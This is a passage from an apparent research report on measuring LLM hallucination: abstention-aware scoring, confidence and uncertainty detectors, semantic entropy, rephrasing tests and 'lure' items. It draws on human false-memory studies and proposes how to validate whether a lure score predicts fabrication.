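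Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that adding more hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. The same objection would apply to a lure test meant to change how developers train models.

An experiment on the same four models tested a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. For the other three models, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points and the error rate by 10 to 32 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for every model.

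Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state in the question how the grader will treat errors and abstentions. When they stated the rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, all four models scored 3 to 20 points higher under that rule than they had without being told it. The safeguard then improved the scores further. But all four models were still overconfident, and at penalties of 3 and 9 each would have scored higher by never answering.

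The experiment shows which scoring rule would favour a cautious model, but not whether accuracy scoring caused the models' errors, because nobody trained the same model under both rules. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so ordinary questions are closer to real use than open rubrics are.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, already penalises errors. Its 6,000 questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and an abstention scores zero. If the same rule is applied to the SimpleQA results, Gemini 3 Pro scores 43 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7, GPT-5 scores 5 and Grok 4 scores 2. The penalty alone moves Claude from last place to second. With a one-point penalty, however, a model still gains on average by guessing when it is 51%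 confident, which is far too low a threshold for questions about drug doses.

### Can models tell when to abstain?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account and argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer must always produce another token, and in their view it has no internal representation of what it does not know, so no reward could teach it when to abstain. They cite their own experiments, in which an external program checked answers against a structured set of facts and blocked every false one.

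That result shows that an external check can work, but it doesn't rule out other remedies. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens, and models already produce it selectively. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence from its token probabilities. The model's error rate fell almost in a straight line as confidence rose (*r* = −0.97), and it abstained more when confidence was low. It behaved as if it had a confidence threshold of about 77%, though nobody had given it one. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger case when they say that incentives cannot supply a missing fact, though Kalai and colleagues already accept this in the pretraining half of their argument.

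Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told models the penalty for a wrong answer, varied it from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked questions from three tests, including the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The models were hardly more likely to abstain as the penalty rose. Also telling them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

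The models' stated confidence was still useful. Wang and colleagues afterwards used the threshold formula to withhold every answer whose stated confidence was too low. This raised GPT-5-mini's average score on Humanity's Last Exam under high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where always abstaining scores zero. So the model had some of the information it needed to abstain but did not use it.

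This result seems to contradict the open-rubric experiment, in which models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But Wang and colleagues tested mostly smaller models on exam problems, while Kalai and colleagues tested larger ones on factual recall. Running both sets of models on both sets of questions would show which difference matters. Wang and colleagues see their result as consistent with the incentive account, since training a model for accuracy does little to teach it to respond to penalties. The result does suggest that stating the rubric is not enough without training.

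Some researchers have tried such training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier methods fixed one penalty during training, so a developer who wanted a more cautious model generally had to train another. The paper's method trains one model to follow any confidence target given in the prompt, and it largely preserves the model's general abilities.

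Confidence scores need careful handling when a model abstains. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), researchers told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no factual answer. Depending on the model, between 6.9% and 79.6% of abstentions came with a score of exactly 0. Some models reported values such as 0.95, which may have reflected confidence in the decision to abstain. Averaging these scores with confidence in real answers would make no sense, so the researchers measured calibration only on questions the models had answered.

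### Questions about things that do not exist

Part of HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues (2025), measures how often a model describes invented animals, medicines, companies and other things as if they were real. The right response to every question is to decline or to say that the thing is unknown, so guessing never helps. Testers can keep inventing names that no model has seen in training.

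A test made up only of invented items gives a perfect score to a model that declines every question. It therefore also needs real items, and these should be obscure, since a model can easily distinguish Paris from an invented city. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a similar contrast for a different purpose, comparing questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable ones. The model has about equally little knowledge in both cases, but the honest response differs. The paper notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes of false answers but do not separate them experimentally.

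Invented names and lures test nearly opposite weaknesses. An invented medicine has an unfamiliar name, and the model has to detect that it has no information about the drug. A lure such as *Life at My Fingertips* is a real book on a subject the model associates with Helen Keller, and the model has to reject her as the author even though everything about the book seems familiar. A model could score very well on HalluLens and still attribute the book to Keller.

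### Detectors that read internal states

Testers can also look for signs of error inside the model by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is wrong. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) used a related method that breaks this activity into thousands of features. In Gemma 2, they found some features that were active when the model could recall facts about the person or film named in a question, and others that were active when it could not.

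Artificially strengthening the "unknown" features made the model decline questions about famous people, while strengthening the "known" features made it invent facts about people who did not exist. This is strong evidence that a transformer can have an internal signal for what it does not know.

It also suggests how a lure error might arise. Keller's name should strongly activate the "known" features, which could make the model less likely to say "I don't know" even when it has not learned who wrote a particular book. A check for familiar names would not distinguish recognising a person from knowing a detail about them. Nobody has tested this with lures. The test would require a model with open weights, so outsiders could not run it on most commercial models.

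### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect arbitrary errors, needs only the model's answers. The tester asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If seven of ten answers name KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib and three name KRAS G12D, *H* is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is zero, whether they are right or wrong.

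A strong lure such as "sleep" could easily produce the second result, and semantic entropy would then give no warning. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), notes that uncertainty-based detectors in general often miss errors that a model makes with high confidence.

The two-answer safeguard in Kalai and colleagues' experiment is a crude version of this method. It left about a third of the wrong answers for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude abstained often even without the check, so it had probably already held back many of its less certain answers.

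### Errors that rephrasing corrects and errors that persist

Kim and colleagues tested more directly which errors the detectors miss. They gave questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and sorted the wrong answers into three groups: semantic illusions, which some rewording corrects; confabulations, which no rewording corrects; and expressed uncertainty. Here, "persistent errors" refers to their confabulations, because "confabulation" has a broader meaning in this report.

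Kim and colleagues generated up to 30 paraphrases of each question, checked that the paraphrases gave no hints, and combined them with several instructions and five randomness settings. Ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels, with an agreement score (κ) of about 0.8 against the full set of 30. Llama gave identically worded replies only 34% of the time across settings, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. They recommend using about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness.

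They labelled the errors twice, the second time with an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know". They also ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table gives average results for the methods that rely on uncertainty, seven of which detect errors.

| | Semantic illusions | Persistent errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, "I don't know" not offered | 62% | 36% | 2% |
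| Missed by detectors | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Detected errors then corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" offered | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors then corrected | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

Giving the model the option to answer "I don't know" cut persistent errors from 36% to 4% of the total, and the detectors missed half of those that remained. The detectors were best at flagging replies in which the model had already expressed doubt, where users need them least. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, and 23 said that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

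The fall to 4% is partly a result of the definitions, because a single expression of doubt under any wording or setting removes an error from the persistent group. The model may still answer the original question wrongly and with full confidence. Most users don't add "if uncertain, say so" to their questions, so the 36% figure may be more relevant to them.

The 50.4% miss rate is an average over seven detectors that differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points, and it concerns a small share of the errors. It also doesn't measure how often a detector wrongly flags correct answers.

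Detectors that relied on doubt in the model's wording were worst at finding persistent errors, while those that read internal states found persistent errors more often than semantic illusions. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a sizeable share of persistent errors, about 20%. That is still low, perhaps because the added text often didn't contain the missing fact.

The semantic illusions may include some lucky guesses. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five settings make 150 attempts, and if each had an independent 1% chance of being right, at least one would be right 78% of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the illusions, though, because Gemma answered the typical one correctly on 17% of paraphrases, and Llama on 13%.

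Those low rates also help reconcile the findings with those of Calderon and colleagues, who found no significant difference between two styles of phrasing in any of 104 comparisons. Rewording can help on one question and hurt on another, so the average hardly changes. A tester should therefore try many wordings of each question rather than search for one good wording for the whole test.

### Which of these errors would a lure test find?

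Suppose a model accepts *Life at My Fingertips* as Keller's book but correctly names Robert Smithdas when asked who wrote it. In Kim and colleagues' terms, this lure error is a semantic illusion, because the model can state the fact when the question is worded differently. A lure test that used only facts the model can otherwise state would find only semantic illusions and miss the persistent errors. Uncertainty-based methods can hardly ever correct persistent errors, and these are the errors they are most likely to miss when the model is allowed to say "I don't know".

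But semantic illusions are also a large problem. When "I don't know" was an option, they made up 64% of errors, and the detectors missed 35.9% of them, or about 23% of all errors. Undetected persistent errors were only about 2% of all errors. Without that option, undetected illusions were roughly 22% of all errors and undetected persistent errors roughly 12%. A test that showed why illusions occur could therefore be valuable even if it showed nothing else.

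These proportions come from two fairly small models. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts tested, and that most of their errors were failures to recall a stored fact. This suggests that illusions may be an even larger share of frontier models' errors. But SimpleQA's questions are more obscure than many Wikipedia facts, so the proportion would depend on the test.

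A lure test can also deliberately include persistent errors, by using authors whose subject the model can identify but whose books it cannot name under any wording. To tell persistent errors from illusions, the tester should ask an open question, such as who wrote *Life at My Fingertips*, in about ten ways. Rewording the yes-or-no question is much less reliable. A model that wrongly answers yes 90% of the time has a 65% chance of answering no at least once in ten independent attempts, which would make the error look like an illusion even if the model could not name the book's author under any wording.

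### The methods compared

| Method | What it measures | Does it show the cause? | Cost | Resistance to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions scored by accuracy | How many answers are right | No | Low, one reply per question | None, since a guess can only help |
| Short questions with a penalty | Knowledge and willingness to abstain, combined | No | Low, one reply per question | Good for guesses below the chosen threshold |
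| Questions about invented things | Whether the model declines when there is nothing to know | Partly, since it cannot have forgotten the answer | Low, with no facts to look up | Good, but a model that always declines scores perfectly |
| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | Partly, since it separates unstable answers from stable ones | Several replies per question, plus grouping | Finds guesses that vary but misses repeated ones |
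| Internal probes and features | Signs of error or unfamiliarity inside the model | Potentially, if changing a feature changes the answer | Needs open weights and labelled examples, then cheap to run | Good, if the signal tracks knowledge |
| Kim and colleagues' rephrasing | Whether any wording brings out the right answer | Partly, since it shows whether the model can produce the fact | About ten wordings per error | Weak, since a lucky guess counts as knowledge |
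| Lure test | Whether false answers follow a theme, an association or a wrong pairing | Yes, if items and controls match well | High, mainly for writing and checking items | Good with controls and true items |

The main advantage of a lure test is that it can show what caused an error, but that advantage depends on careful matching. The work involved is also harder to reduce than for the other methods, because each new set of lures has to be researched and each lure checked to make sure it is false.

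## Checking whether a lure score predicts fabrication in use

For someone choosing between models, writing and checking lures is worth the work only if the score predicts fabrication in ordinary use. Psychologists have studied a similar question in people and have mostly found that lure errors do little to predict a person's other memory errors.

### Do people who accept lures make other memory errors?

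Most of the evidence comes from the misinformation task, in which people witness an event, receive false details about it, and later report some of those details as things they saw. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship between DRM and misinformation false memories*, gave this task and a DRM test to 432 students in Beijing. In one slide show, a thief hid behind a door, and a written account later put him behind a tree. The students chose the false details 32% of the time and wrong answers that nobody had suggested 8% of the time. They also accepted 66% of critical lures. But the correlation between the two kinds of error was only .12, so students' lure scores explained about 1.4% of the variation in how much misinformation they accepted.

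*"False Memory" is a linguistic convenience* (Bernstein, Scoboria and colleagues, 2017) found almost the same correlation among students in Canada, as did *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?* (Nichols and Loftus, 2019) among students in California. Other studies found no link, including *False Memory Tasks Do Not Reliably Predict Other False Memories* (Patihis, Frenda and Loftus, 2018) and *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* (Devitt and Foster, 2025). The 2025 study also tested people aged 65 and over.

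| Study | People tested | Correlation between accepting lures and accepting misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 432 | .12 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 353 | .13 |
| Nichols and Loftus | Up to 283 | .14 |
| Patihis and colleagues | 163 | .01 |
| *False Memory ≠ False Memory* | 120 | −.03 |
| Devitt and Foster, younger adults | 151 | −.01 |
| Devitt and Foster, older adults | 151 | −.03 |

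These results are unlikely to come from unreliable tests hiding a real link. Nichols and Loftus cite a study in which people's lure errors correlated .76 with their lure errors two weeks later. Correcting Zhu and colleagues' figure for the reliability of their two tests (.76 and .63) raises it only to about .17. *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, which reported a null result, tested 120 people. That gave it an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .23, but it could easily have missed one of .12. The studies are therefore compatible with a weak link or none, but not with a strong one.

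Bernstein and colleagues' data also show that other scores from the same DRM test predicted misinformation errors better than the lure score did.

| Score on the DRM test | Correlation with accepting misinformation |
|---|---|
| Studied words recalled | −.23 |
| Other unstudied words accepted | .21 |
| Other intrusions in recall | .17 |
| Lures accepted | .13 |
| Lures recalled | −.04 |

People with poor memories and people who accepted words at random were more likely to accept misinformation. The lures, the difficult part of the test to design, added little to the prediction.

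The results for suggested childhood events are just as mixed. Bernstein and colleagues told students that a computer profile showed they had once been sick after eating spoiled peach yogurt. Students who came to believe this accepted more lures (*r* = .23), but five other measures of the suggestion's effect correlated with lure acceptance at between −.02 and .10. Bernstein and colleagues also describe an experiment in which children who developed a full false memory of a hot-air balloon ride recalled 35% of lures, compared with 21% for children who developed none. The first group had only 13 children. In Nichols and Loftus's study, some people later reported having performed simple actions they had only imagined. These errors correlated with lure errors at .19 at most.

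Lure errors may have more in common with errors that also depend on meaning. In *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions*, the suggested details were related in meaning to what people had seen, and the correlations with DRM errors were higher, from .23 to .38 after adjusting for age. But Gross, Dickison and colleagues (2020) combined the DRM and misinformation procedures in a single task and found no reliable relationship (*No Evidence That DRM and Misinformation False Memory Are Related*).

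Results for recombined items also conflict. *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition* (Ball, Robison and colleagues, 2021) concludes that some people are consistently more prone to both lure errors and recombination errors, perhaps because they are worse at using remembered details to reject false items. Devitt and Foster had people study words such as "snowman" and "sandcastle" and then tested them on "sandman". Among younger adults, errors on these recombined words correlated .39 with DRM lure errors, but the correlation fell to .06 after the researchers subtracted each person's errors on entirely new words. Most of the apparent link could therefore have come from a general readiness to say yes to any word, although subtracting one noisy score from another also makes a real link harder to detect.

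Devitt and Foster also came closest to testing errors in everyday life. They asked 45 older adults how often they did things like forget appointments, and found no relationship between their answers and their lure errors. The evidence is weak because the sample was small, the DRM test was not very reliable (α = .59), and the questionnaire also covered lapses of attention and clumsiness.

### Lure errors in patients with memory disorders

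Schacter, Verfaellie and Pradere (1996), in *The Neuropsychology of Memory Illusions*, found that patients with amnesia recognised fewer studied words than healthy controls and also accepted fewer lures, although one might expect their loss of detail to make them accept more. The gist account can explain this if amnesia weakens memory for the theme as well as for the words, because someone who no longer knows that the list was about sleep has no particular reason to accept "sleep".

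According to *Suppression of false recognition in Alzheimer's disease*, healthy people recognised more studied words and accepted fewer lures each time the lists were repeated. Patients with amnesia also recognised more studied words, but their lure errors did not fall. In patients with Korsakoff amnesia, a type usually linked to heavy drinking, lure errors rose. These patients may have learned the theme through repetition without remembering enough detail to reject the lure.

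The type of test also matters. In another experiment, patients with amnesia from damage to deep brain structures that support memory produced more false memories than controls in immediate recall but made fewer false recognitions. Patients with frontal lobe damage and no amnesia also produced more false memories in recall. The researchers concluded that unusually high rates of false memory depend on a person remembering part of the list, being able to extract its gist, and checking answers poorly.

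A low lure score can therefore mean excellent memory or very little memory. Studies of healthy people also suggest that the score is ambiguous. Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, found that people with more specific memories recalled more studied words and fewer lures. But in *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task*, people with better semantic memory, or general knowledge, accepted more lures but not more of the other unstudied words.

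Ranking models by lure errors alone could give a model that has learned nothing about Helen Keller the same good score as one that has learned her full bibliography.

It is less clear whether patients who confabulate accept more lures than other patients with amnesia. Comparing patients by the site of their brain damage does not answer this, because not everyone with frontal damage confabulates. Schnider (2003) reports that confabulating patients were no more likely than other patients with amnesia to answer questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Some confabulating patients performed normally on a simple recognition test. Confabulation in patients therefore does not seem to be a general habit of filling gaps, and a test made of invented names would not distinguish these patients from others with amnesia.

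### What the human results imply for models

These correlations may not apply directly to models, because students at one university have fairly similar memories, while models differ widely in size, training data and how often they abstain. Correlations tend to be larger when the things compared vary more, so lure scores could track fabrication across models even if they barely track other errors across students.

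The misinformation task may also be the wrong comparison. It measures whether people accept a false detail from someone else, but a model that invents a dissertation title produces the error itself. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* raises the possibility that lure errors correlate with other errors that people generate themselves. Nichols and Loftus cite studies in which people who reported past lives or abduction by aliens made more lure errors than others. But these groups are unusual, and not every study of them found a difference.

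Still, the human results mean we shouldn't presume a strong link. Psychologists call all these errors "false memories", yet a person's score on one task only weakly predicts their score on another. Calling a model's errors "hallucinations" or "confabulations" gives no better reason to expect them to be correlated. De Langis and colleagues note that a single experiment on a model is weak evidence because the result may depend on the particular task, so they recommend looking for agreement across different tasks. Anyone who offers a lure score as a measure of fabrication risk should have to show that it predicts fabrication.

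### A validation study

The following design is a proposal for testing that link.

1. Choose many models from many developers. After accounting for accuracy and abstention, a study needs about 31 models for an 80% chance of detecting a remaining correlation of .5, and about 87 models for a correlation of .3. These numbers assume that the models are independent. Ten versions of one model share much of their training and provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. Each model should also run with the same settings throughout. De Langis and colleagues compressed their larger models to fit their hardware, for instance, and a compressed model may behave differently from the original.

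2. Give every model the lure test. Calculate separate scores for theme-consistent, associated and recombined items, and keep the results for true items and unrelated controls. Then split the lures randomly into two halves and compare the models' scores on each. If the halves disagree about which models do well, the score is too unreliable to predict anything else.

3. Record each model's accuracy and abstention rate on an existing test of short factual questions, along with its score on questions about invented things. These scores are cheaper to obtain, so the lure score has to add something to them.

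4. Measure fabrication in three realistic tasks, on topics that the lure test does not use. First, ask for references on narrow subjects and check each one in a library catalogue, counting invented works separately from real works with the wrong author. Second, ask for short biographies of moderately well-known people and check every name, date and event. Third, provide long documents, ask for summaries, and count the claims that the documents do not support. The third task concerns information in the prompt, so it needs a lure score based on prompt-held information too.

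5. Count false claims stated without doubt, both per response and as a share of all checkable claims. A model that writes two cautious sentences will make fewer errors than one that writes a page, even if each of its claims is just as likely to be false. The people who check the claims should not know which model wrote them.

6. Test whether the lure score improves the prediction. The simplest version compares two equations:

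fabrication rate = *a* + *b* × accuracy + *c* × abstention rate

fabrication rate = *a* + *b* × accuracy + *c* × abstention rate + *d* × lure score

The researchers fit both equations to the models from all developers but one, predict the fabrication rates of the remaining developer's models, and repeat this for each developer. The lure score is useful if the second equation makes clearly smaller errors than the first on models it was not fitted to. The researchers should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify running the lure test. They should also check for a curved relationship, since models with very little knowledge and models with excellent knowledge may both accept few lures.

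### Why a correlation across models can mislead

Better models tend to do better on almost every test. They could accept fewer lures and invent fewer references simply because they know more, even if the two errors have nothing else in common. The partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for accuracy. With *L* for the lure score, *F* for the fabrication rate and *A* for accuracy, it is

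*r*(*L*,*F* | *A*) = [*r*(*L*,*F*) − *r*(*L*,*A*) × *r*(*F*,*A*)] / √{[1 − *r*(*L*,*A*)²] × [1 − *r*(*F*,*A*)²]}.

Suppose that, across models, accuracy correlates −.70 with lure errors and −.80 with fabrication. The product of these correlations is .56, so if lure errors and fabrication also correlate at .56, their partial correlation controlling for accuracy is zero. A chart of the models would still show a clear trend, but lure scores would not improve a prediction of fabrication based on accuracy. If lure errors and fabrication correlated at .70 instead, the partial correlation would be about .33.

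In Zhu and colleagues' human data, by contrast, using the same formula to account for errors on unrelated words lowers the correlation between lure errors and misinformation errors only from .12 to about .10. In their misinformation test, people chose among three answers, so a habit of saying yes could not produce errors on both tests. The small correlation therefore seems to have another cause, such as a generally poor ability to tell old items from new ones.

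For models, the baseline needs to include abstention as well as accuracy, because some models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, often decline to answer. If a study left out abstention, a lure score that only reflected a model's caution could easily seem to predict fabrication.

### Comparing topics within one model

Comparing topics within a single model avoids much of this problem, because the model's size, training and general ability stay the same. An evaluator can then check whether the model fabricates more about authors for whom it accepts lures.

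Some differences remain because a model knows more about some authors than others. The tester should compare authors who are about equally famous and for whom the model can name a similar number of real books. In an invented example with 100 such authors, the model recognises their subjects but can name few of their titles.

| Response to the theme-consistent lure | Authors | Authors with an invented or misattributed book in an open-ended bibliography |
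|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Rejected | 60 | 27 (45%) |

The 25-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. General ability cannot explain it either, because every answer came from the same model. The tester should then repeat the comparison with unrelated titles. If the model's acceptance of those titles predicts fabrication just as well, the lure score probably reflects a readiness to say yes about certain authors rather than reliance on gist.

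A more direct check is whether the same false title appears in both tasks. If a model accepts *Life at My Fingertips* as Keller's and also lists it in her bibliography in a separate conversation, the lure has predicted a specific fabrication. Such matches will not happen often, because a model can make up many titles that the tester never thought of.

Comparing topics within one model yields hundreds of cases, so it is much easier to do well than a study of 87 models. But it only shows which topics a model is more likely to fabricate about. A lure score could predict that well and still be useless for predicting which models fabricate more.

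### Results that would count for and against the test

The evidence for the lure test would be strongest if lure scores clearly improved predictions of fabrication by models from new developers, beyond what accuracy and abstention predict, in at least two of the three realistic tasks. Theme-consistent lures should also predict fabrication better than unrelated controls, and the link between lure scores and fabrication should appear across topics within several models. An improvement on citations alone would be less convincing, because a lure test about books already resembles a request for references.

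Several results would count against using the lure score to predict fabrication. The score might correlate with fabrication but add no predictive value once researchers account for accuracy and abstention. Unrelated controls might predict fabrication as well as the lures do, much as other unstudied words did in Bernstein and colleagues' study. In that case a tester could drop the lures and use a simpler test. The score might also predict errors for older models but not newer ones, which would make it a poor guide to the next release.

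If the newest models reject nearly every lure, their scores will be too similar to predict how often they fabricate. Harder lures or token probabilities might then reveal differences. If neither does, and the models still differ in how often they invent references, the lure test does not measure whatever causes those inventions.
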